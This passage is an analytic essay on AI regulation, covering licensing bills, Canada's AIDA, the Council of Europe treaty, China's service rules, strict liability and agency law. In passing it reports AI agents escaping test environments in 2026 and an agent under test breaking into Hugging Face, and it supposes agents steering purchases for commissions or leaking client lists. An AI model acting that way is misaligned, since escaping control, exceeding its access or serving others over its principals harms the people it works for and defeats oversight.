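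AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who observes that we knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, AI lacks good tests partly because developers don't need a licence. A company that can't sell without evidence will pay for the research, whereas a rich company facing only fines can treat them as a business expense.

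This argument seems right about incentives, but the agency also has to be able to refuse a licence. Before the thalidomide disaster, the FDA reviewed new drugs, but the law did not specify what testing companies had to do, and the maker of thalidomide had run no controlled trials. An AI licensing law could easily start with the same gap, requiring review without specifying what tests developers must run.

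In the United States, licensing also faces a constitutional objection. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone publishes. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and struck down the licence requirement for exporting it, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could make the same argument about publishing a model's weights.

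People read source code to understand it, but almost nobody reads a model's billions of weights. A licence based on what a model can do, such as break into computers, would be easier to defend than one based on what it says. Clear criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would also help.

Scherer worried mainly about how an agency would find qualified staff. When a technology is new, the only people who understand its risks may be those building it, and private companies can pay them far more than an agency can. Experts on one generation of AI may also struggle to judge the next. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" any new agency that lacks scientific expertise.

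Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way around this shortage. The government would set the goals and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators could pay competitive salaries, while elected officials would still decide how much risk was acceptable. But the regulators might compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would need enough experts of its own to notice, though fewer than if it tested every model itself.

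### What legislators proposed instead

The laws and drafts that followed borrowed parts of the licensing idea without adopting it in full.

| Measure | Control over release | Is it a licence? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No, the developer judges the risk first | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plan and report | No | In force since January 2026 |
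| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Compulsory federal testing | Partly | Introduced in September 2025 |
| House draft | Outside audits twice a year | No | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Senate draft | Government can block unsafe models | Not quite | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No, it is voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

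SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan before training began, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. They would not have needed approval to release a model, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules belonged at the federal level.

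Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in a risky setting. The first objection is fair, but it is a better argument for a wider law or a better threshold than for no law.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers of models above the same computing threshold must publish a report when they release one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework, although journalists and rivals can read it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest can face penalties of up to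 $1 million per violation.

The 2025 federal bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems for testing before release. The tests would assess the risk that someone turns a system into a weapon or that people lose control of it, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Energy Department would also gather evidence for later rules.

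Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports a threshold of 10^26 calculations and a fine of $1 million for each day a system operates without clearance. The fine is for skipping the programme, so companies would have to take a test but would not have to pass it, as they would under a licence. Such a law may still lead to licensing.

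### The federal drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act on liability for agents, released a 269-page proposal. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An audit may find a problem six months after release, so it works more like a regular inspection than a licence.

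For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that this could displace three existing state laws on frontier developers, of which SB 53 is probably the best known. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours. Their complaint about timing was reasonable, because a state that found a gap in the audits could not pass its own development rules to fill it until the three years were over.

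The Senate negotiations in September came closer to licensing. Stan, drawing on a Reuters report, describes a draft that would let the government block the most advanced developers from releasing unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was negotiating with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should test the models.

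Those details will determine whether the draft works as a licence in practice. If a developer only has to tell the government about a model a week before release, officials will rarely know enough to block it, but a developer that has to wait until government experts finish testing effectively needs permission to release. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which suggests they would have to wait.

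The White House chose voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, and on 3 December the administration set dates for carrying it out. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

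The auditors could still be useful, because an outsider with access to the company may see a danger before it releases a model. But they can't stop the release, and they depend on the company for their contract. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

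## Laws that regulate AI as an activity or service

A law can regulate an activity without requiring a licence, by imposing duties on anyone who carries it out. The Canadian government proposed such a law for AI in June 2022, but Parliament never passed it. The Council of Europe later wrote a treaty on AI activities, and China has regulated generative AI as a service since 2023. American courts could also apply an older liability rule for unusually dangerous activities.

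### Canada's "regulated activity"

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one part of Bill C-27, which otherwise dealt with privacy. Most of its duties depended on a definition that Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, set beside the later changes. A "regulated activity" was either of the following, if someone did it "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce":

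- processing data about human activities, or making such data available, in order to design, develop or use an AI system
- designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use, or managing its operations

No sale was therefore required. A national bank that wrote its own loan software and never sold it would still have been developing and operating an AI system.

*Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes the duties set out in the bill. Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was "high-impact" and, if it was, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their measures worked, and keep records. Companies that supplied or operated a high-impact system also had to publish a plain description of it and notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The minister could order an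 audit at the company's expense, or order the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) explains how companies would share these duties. A university researcher who publishes a model would have none, because the work is not commercial and a model alone is not a complete system. If Firm A trains the model into a high-impact system and sells it, Firm A would have to test the system and document its limits. If Firm B runs the system, Firm B would have to respect those limits and monitor the results. If the system caused harm, Firm B would be liable only if it had neglected its own duties.

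A company prosecuted for breaking these rules could have defended itself by showing that it had taken due care. This standard was close to negligence, but the state would have enforced it, and victims would have received no compensation under the bill.

### The constitutional reason

Canada's provinces control most local business, while the federal Parliament can regulate trade that crosses provincial or national borders. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, calls this trade power the "backbone" of the bill. The trade power explains why the bill included a condition about international and interprovincial trade. The government later dropped the activities from the bill but kept that condition, so the trade power does not explain the choice to regulate activities.

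Scassa gives another reason for regulating activities. Canada's privacy law applies when an organisation collects or uses personal data in the course of commercial activity, so it matters whether the exchange is commercial. AIDA was meant to prevent harm while companies were still designing their systems, so it had to cover design work done inside a company, perhaps years before the company dealt with a customer.

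The trade power suited this purpose badly. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*, lawyer David Fraser testified that Parliament had little power over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto or a small Nova Scotia company that adopts an AI system. Scassa reads the law as covering a business with customers outside its own province. If two private clinics in Halifax used the same program to decide which patients to see first, but only one also treated patients from New Brunswick, that clinic might have had to monitor the program, while the other would not have had to. A law aimed at suppliers has less of this problem, because software is usually sold across provincial borders even when people use it locally.

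### How the bill moved towards product law

In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent Parliament extensive amendments to AIDA that deleted the term "regulated activity". His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explained that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development. Their obligations would apply once a system was on the market or in use, which would bring AIDA into line with the EU's AI Act.

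| | Bill of 2022 | Amendments of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Carrying on a regulated activity | Making a system or model available, or managing a system's operations |
| High-impact systems | Left to later regulations | Seven classes of intended use, including recruitment and healthcare |
| Duties | Mostly shared by everyone responsible for a system | Separate lists for model developers, suppliers and operators |
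| Changed systems | No specific rule | Can count as new systems |
| Investigations | The minister | An AI and Data Commissioner |

Most of this is a product framing, and the department compared the list of high-impact uses with the lists in laws on hazardous products. But the operator's duties fit an activity framing. Operators of general-purpose systems would have had to arrange human oversight and test the safeguards. If a system caused serious harm, or the safeguards against such harm failed, its operator would have had to stop it until better safeguards were in place. The department wanted this duty to cover near misses, in which only luck or outside help had prevented an injury.

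The amendments were stricter than the AI Act about changes to general-purpose systems. Any change that could create different risks or weaken the safeguards would have made the result a legally distinct system, even if the company had planned the change. Read literally, this rule could have required a new outside assessment each time an agent learned a risky strategy.

AIDA died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending its session, on 6 January 2025. Critics' main complaint was that nobody could tell what the bill required. The Green MP Elizabeth May pointed out, in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, that it defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations nobody had written. Scassa called it almost "a regulatory blank cheque". The lawyer Barry Sookman told a House of Commons committee that it was "fundamentally flawed", partly because a law must let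 people know what it regulates.

Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* also objects that the bill covered development, arguing that AI reasonably presents a risk only when someone deploys and uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is a good counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing the agent responsible. The 2022 bill might have covered such a test if the regulations had classed the agent as high-impact. The amended version probably would not have, unless OpenAI had already put the agent into use.

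Canada has not replaced AIDA. A new privacy bill, C-36, reached the House of Commons on 15 June 2026. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36 (Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act) introduced*, it regulates automated decisions but does not revive AIDA.

### A human rights treaty about activities

AIDA exempted federal government institutions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, addressed governments first in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

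This wording followed an instruction from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers to write a convention on lifecycle activities, according to an early version of the drafters' explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The final *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The treaty's purpose is to apply human rights obligations that states already have. The report's examples of activities run from planning and data collection through testing and operation to retirement, and it notes that the cycle may start again after a substantial change.

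Regulating AI as an activity suits a human rights body because human rights law judges conduct. If a welfare office stops a family's benefits on the advice of a program, a human rights court asks whether the office treated the family lawfully, even if the program worked as its maker intended. The Council of Europe also runs no common market, so it has no system of product checks to extend. Cybil Portal's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives another reason, which is that a treaty that does not regulate a particular technology should take longer to go out of date.

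The treaty is much weaker on companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treatment of public and private users to the fact that states negotiated the treaty.

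The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is more sensible than exempting all research or regulating all of it. The convention would not apply to a company training a model in a sealed environment, but it would apply to a test that gave an agent access to strangers' medical records.

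The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed that day. Canada signed in February 2025, a month after its own bill had died. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It was not yet in force in June 2025, when the European Commission, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), asked EU governments to approve the EU's formal conclusion of the treaty.

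The EU intends to implement the convention mainly through the AI Act. A party can use a domestic law about products to carry out an international duty about activities, because the treaty lets each party choose how to achieve the required result. A state that relies only on checks before sale may still fail to meet that duty, for example if its own officials use an approved system unlawfully.

### China's rules for AI services

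China regulates the company that offers AI to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued the final rules on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). An April draft had covered the development of generative AI "products" for public services. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers the use of generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to people in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public.

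A provider must take responsibility for the output as a producer of online content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers include companies that offer their model through a programming interface, so a model developer has these duties even when another company runs the app.

Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which can include a chatbot with many users. The provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm under rules written earlier for recommendation systems. Those rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file, but in practice regulators have reviewed public chatbots before letting them open, so the process has often worked like a licence.

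The Chinese rules are clearer than AIDA about who must act, and the duties last as long as the service does. If a provider retrains its chatbot and the new version gives illegal answers, the provider must correct them, whatever an earlier assessment found. But the rules serve political censorship, since providers must uphold "core socialist values". Another government could copy the filing system without that requirement. The rules are also limited by their focus on content, because an AI agent may do its most serious damage by moving money or deleting files.

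### Abnormally dangerous activities

Canada and China rely on regulators. Liability law has an older form of the activity framing, which makes people strictly liable for certain activities. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself.

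American courts call these activities abnormally dangerous. One traditional test has six factors: the likelihood of harm, its probable severity, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and its value to the community. The Restatement (Third) of Torts reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions, but driving does not because it is in common usage.

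The condition about care excludes many hazardous businesses. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable after thousands of gallons leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's acts, wants to extend the doctrine to the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares the developers of these systems to someone who uses dynamite near other people's homes. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* sets out two ways to do this. Courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable and uncontrollable systems as abnormally dangerous, or state legislatures could impose strict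 liability by statute.

Weil's proposal would fill several gaps in product liability. A victim would not have to show that the system was a product, that it had a defect or that anyone had sold it. The European Parliament's 2020 model of operator liability had similar advantages, but Weil's proposal also covers training. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and disabled a hospital's equipment, the hospital could sue.

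Strict liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore add punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked such a catastrophe.

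Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If the same weakness has a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident first, punitive damages of $1 billion for that accident would make the developer face the full expected loss in advance ($10 million ÷ 0.01). But if the chance of a smaller accident is only one in 100,000, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Punitive damages can therefore work this way only if smaller accidents are much more likely than the catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a new kind of system.

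### Is building AI like using dynamite?

One objection is that "AI development" covers many activities, from building spam filters and weather forecasts to building agents that can break into computers. Another is that dynamite is known to be dangerous, while experts still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a disaster. Even careful developers could have to pay for every accident in an industry that mostly does good.

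Weil answers the first point by narrowing the category to advanced systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or control. Courts already make similar distinctions. For example, demolition with explosives can be treated as abnormally dangerous even though construction is not. A judge would find the line harder to draw for AI. The developer of a new model may not know whether it falls into the category until something goes wrong, so a statute with a threshold based on training computation or tested abilities would be fairer than leaving the decision to a jury.

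The disagreement about danger is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a risk can be highly significant without being likely. A 1 per cent chance of killing thousands of people would surely qualify. The claimant would still need evidence of the risk, and the escapes of 2026 provide some. But if a properly sealed test environment would have prevented those escapes, they resemble the leak from the tank car, and negligence law could deal with them. The argument for strict liability is strongest for dangers that remain after a developer has followed the best available practice.

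The common-usage condition is probably harder to meet. More than a billion people use AI, far more than use dynamite. Weil's supporters can reply that only a few companies train the most advanced models, but the Restatement's commentary treats electricity cables as common even though one company may run them all, because most people are connected to them. By that reasoning, a court might accept that training or testing a frontier model is uncommon but reject the same argument for a chatbot already in millions of homes.

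The doctrine also covers only physical harm, including damage to property, and only harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, its operator is not strictly liable. An AI company could be strictly liable if its agent sabotaged a power station, but other laws would apply if its chatbot ruined someone's reputation or lost their savings.

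Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the incentive, but a lawsuit cannot stop a dangerous test that is already running, whereas a regulator with the power AIDA gave the minister could.

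### Who carries on the activity?

An operator's duties last as long as the activity does, so they cover what a system learns in use. If an AI purchasing agent learns to favour suppliers that offer illegal discounts, its operator has to notice and intervene. The duties also cover actions that nobody individually approved, because the operator must supervise the agent as a whole.

The operator can be hard to identify. The Canadian companion document defined managing a system's operations as supervising it in use, which included starting or stopping it, controlling access to its output and altering its settings. If a law firm rents an agent that runs on the developer's servers, both companies fit this definition, because the developer can shut the agent down and updates it every week, while the firm chooses its tasks and reads its work. The government wanted monitoring duties to match each company's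 influence over the risk, but after an accident each could argue that the other had more influence.

A legislature can reduce this problem by naming one company that must always act, as China does with the service provider, and adding duties for others where they have real control. It can also avoid some of the vagueness in the duties. AIDA was vague mainly because it left the details to regulations, and the AI Act has a similar difficulty with its unfinished standards. But an activity law has to cover many ways of using the same system, so some of its duties will always be general. A duty to "monitor the agent appropriately" can apply to both a law firm and a power station, but each will need more specific guidance to know what to do.

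## Agency law and the software that acts for someone

Applying an activity law requires deciding which company operates an AI agent. Agency law starts from the person or firm the agent acts for, which is often easier to establish. If a bakery's purchasing software orders flour, the flour is clearly for the bakery. It is less clear whether the software is legally the bakery's agent, and when that matters.

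### What makes someone an agent

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Suppose first that the bakery employs a human buyer called Ana:

1. **Consent.** The bakery shows that it wants Ana to act on its behalf and under its control, and Ana agrees.
2. **Actual authority.** Ana has this when she reasonably believes, from what the bakery has told her, that it wants her to take a particular step. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that it includes implied authority for whatever she reasonably understands the task to need. If her job is to keep the bakery in flour, she can probably pay for delivery too.
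3. **Apparent authority.** The bakery privately limits Ana to $2,000 an order, but she orders $9,000 of flour. The order still binds the bakery if the supplier reasonably believed she had authority because of something the bakery did, such as making her head of purchasing.
4. **Duties.** Ana must be loyal to the bakery, stay within her actual authority and follow lawful instructions. She may not take a secret commission from the supplier. In return, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes, the bakery must indemnify her when she acts within her authority.
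5. **Wrongs.** The bakery's vicarious liability for Ana covers what she does in her job, but not an independent course of conduct that she did not intend to serve any purpose of the bakery. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes this from negligent supervision, where the bakery is liable for its own failure to train or supervise her.

Two of these rules depend on the agent's state of mind. Actual authority requires the agent to hold a reasonable belief, and the limit on vicarious liability depends on what the employee intended. Apparent authority depends instead on the bakery's conduct and the supplier's belief, so a court could apply it to a program without deciding whether the program believes anything.

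### Electronic agents as tools

American law already lets software make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law for the states, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The drafters had in mind online bookshops and car makers whose computers order parts. In their view, the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the act.

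Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The official comments describe it as a tool and generally hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn from experience and write their own instructions. They thought courts might then interpret the definition differently, but did not explain what the new interpretation should be.

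The Restatement, drafted under the law professor Deborah DeMott, contains a similar view. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". At common law, agency is a relationship between persons, and a program is an instrument of the person using it.

For the bakery, the difference between an agent and a tool would matter mainly when an order goes wrong:

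| Order | Human buyer | Purchasing software treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500, within the limit | Binds the bakery | Binds the bakery |
| $9,000, and the supplier has no reason to suspect a limit | Binds the bakery, which can sue the buyer | Probably binds the bakery, which can at most sue the software's maker |
| $9,000, and the supplier knows about the limit | Does not bind the bakery | The bakery has to rely on contract law's rules on mistakes |

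The rules on mistakes will often produce the same result as agency law in the last case, because a supplier generally cannot take advantage of an error it knows about. But courts developed those rules mostly for people who misread a price or typed the wrong number. The mistake is harder to identify if the software worked as designed and rated $9,000 of flour as a good buy. Under agency law, a court only has to ask whether the supplier could reasonably believe that the bakery had authorised the order.

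### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known dispute about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

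Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The tribunal made two adding errors of $10 each. On its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

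The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not rely on agency law or decide whether the chatbot was an agent. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, which is closer to the American view of an electronic agent as a tool. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada, since a company is usually responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

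Whether a claim rests on negligence or apparent authority will matter more as chatbots improve. Suppose an airline tests its chatbot on 100,000 questions and corrects every error it finds, but the chatbot still misleads one passenger. The passenger might lose a negligence claim because the airline was careful. Under apparent authority, the airline's care would be irrelevant. The airline put the chatbot where customers ask about fares, so a passenger could reasonably believe that the chatbot was authorised to state the terms. Apparent authority would not protect someone who talked the chatbot into offering a free flight every week for life, because nobody could reasonably believe that the airline had authorised such an offer.

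### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that every company turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability.

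The federal laws Mobley relies on apply to employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied software. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The alleged agent was therefore the company, which can agree to act for someone, owe duties and pay damages.

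Lin asked whether the employers had delegated a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by age and then excludes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer made the decision. Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating this work to a person from delegating it to a machine. An appeals court had earlier treated a firm that calculated retirement benefits as the employer's agent, without considering how the firm calculated them.

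She also described a gap in liability that her reading would close. If a vendor secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, employers using it could not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the design. The vendor would not be liable either unless it counted as an agent.

This reasoning departs from ordinary agency law because the Restatement requires the principal to have control over the agent. Lin treated the allegation that Workday was not under its customers' tight control as a reason to make it directly liable. She could do so because she was interpreting discrimination statutes that courts read broadly. A court hearing a claim over a lost shipment or a bad investment would have no such statute to interpret.

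The test also suits a product built for hiring better than a general office agent. If a manager asks a general agent to fill a vacancy and it rejects 150 people, its developer has performed a traditional employer's function without agreeing to recruit for anyone. Lin's focus on the delegated function would support holding the developer liable, but agency law usually requires consent, which would weigh against liability.

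The case has grown since 2024. In 2025 the court preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants can challenge practices that disproportionately harm older people, even without proof of intent (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday was an agent.

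### No autonomy defence, no personhood

California has barred the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

The law was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. It cited Air Canada as one that had tried, but relied on a news report that wrongly attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline.

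Two business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), expressly allows such evidence. If an agent deletes a customer's records, its developer cannot argue that the agent, rather than the company, did it. But the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, and the agent's autonomy may be the main evidence for that. The customer still has to prove every part of the claim.

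A few states have also legislated against AI personhood. Idaho prohibited it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred public bodies from granting or recognising it in 2024. These laws rule out an American version of the electronic person. They also make it harder for a court to call software an agent, if an agent must be a person. Businesses can still make contracts through software, because that only requires treating the software as a tool.

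Legal personhood might not achieve much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents can act without any legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a responsible human, a problem that a statute denying them personhood does not solve.

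### The case for treating software as an agent

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents. They wanted to protect the people who use or deal with such programs, not to give the programs rights. Courts could then apply agency law's developed rules about authority. In the case of the $9,000 flour order, those rules can protect the supplier if it was innocent, or the bakery if the supplier should have known something was wrong.

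Most scholars think the common law does not allow this. Kolt cites Anthony Bellia, who argued that giving bots actual authority would create a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Kolt also cites Shawn Bayern, who proposed the company without human members and thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms. One possible compromise is to apply more of agency law as systems become more autonomous. That would be hard in practice, because a supplier cannot tell from an order how autonomous the software behind it was. A simpler solution would be to borrow the test of reasonable belief without calling the software an agent.

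Anat Lior considers injuries rather than contracts. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises her proposal as making principals strictly liable for harm caused by AI, by analogy with an employer's liability for employees. Several principals, such as a developer and a deployer, could be jointly liable. Manufacturers would bear much of the liability, as would hackers after a security breach. Strict liability would help victims of AI behaviour that nobody could have foreseen.

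The analogy is incomplete, however, because an employer is liable for a tort that its employee committed, and software cannot commit a tort if it owes nobody a duty of care. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that since AI systems have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of conduct. If a firm's AI agent emails a client list to a competitor, for instance, a court could ask whether a reasonable clerk would have done so, and make the firm pay if not.

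This works well for tasks that people also do. It is less helpful when a software agent reviews 10,000 contracts in an hour, because no clerk could work that fast, even carelessly. A court would have to decide whether to compare the agent with other software or with a careful lawyer, who would have read far fewer contracts.

### Consent and loyalty

The software's lack of consent is probably the least serious objection to treating it as an agent. A human agent has to consent because agency imposes demanding duties that nobody should have to owe unwillingly. Software does not need this protection. The user's consent matters more, and people usually give it when they connect an agent to their email or bank account, although they may not understand everything they have allowed it to do.

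An agent's duty of loyalty is harder to replace. Suppose the bakery's software steers orders towards a mill that pays the software's developer a commission. If Ana took such a payment, the bakery could sue her for it. The software receives nothing, and the developer may never have agreed to be loyal to the bakery. The best solution seems to be putting the duty on the developer, much as *Mobley* treats the vendor as the agent.

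Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents rather than to assign liability. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, have wide discretion and fail to pursue the user's interests. Principals normally respond to such problems by offering incentives, monitoring the agent and enforcing its duties. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. A bonus or the threat of a lawsuit, for example, does not motivate software.

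Monitoring may be easier than this suggests. A developer can put software through 5,000 simulated negotiations before it is used and keep a complete record of its work, which the bakery cannot do with Ana. The tests would not reveal every kind of disloyalty, but they could show whether the software favours one mill at equal prices.

An agent that is too loyal can also be dangerous. A human agent only has to follow lawful instructions, and faces personal liability for breaking the law on the principal's behalf. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes "law-following AI", whose supporters would design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They would treat these agents as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons. This could stop people from using AI agents as "henchmen", but someone still has to be liable when the design fails.

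### Which agent was it?

Agency law assumes that an agent remains the same individual over time. Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends when the agent dies or ceases to exist. If a developer replaces the model behind the bakery's software, it is unclear whether the old agent has ceased to exist and therefore lost its authority. Suppliers would be protected either way, because apparent authority lasts as long as they reasonably believe the software has authority.

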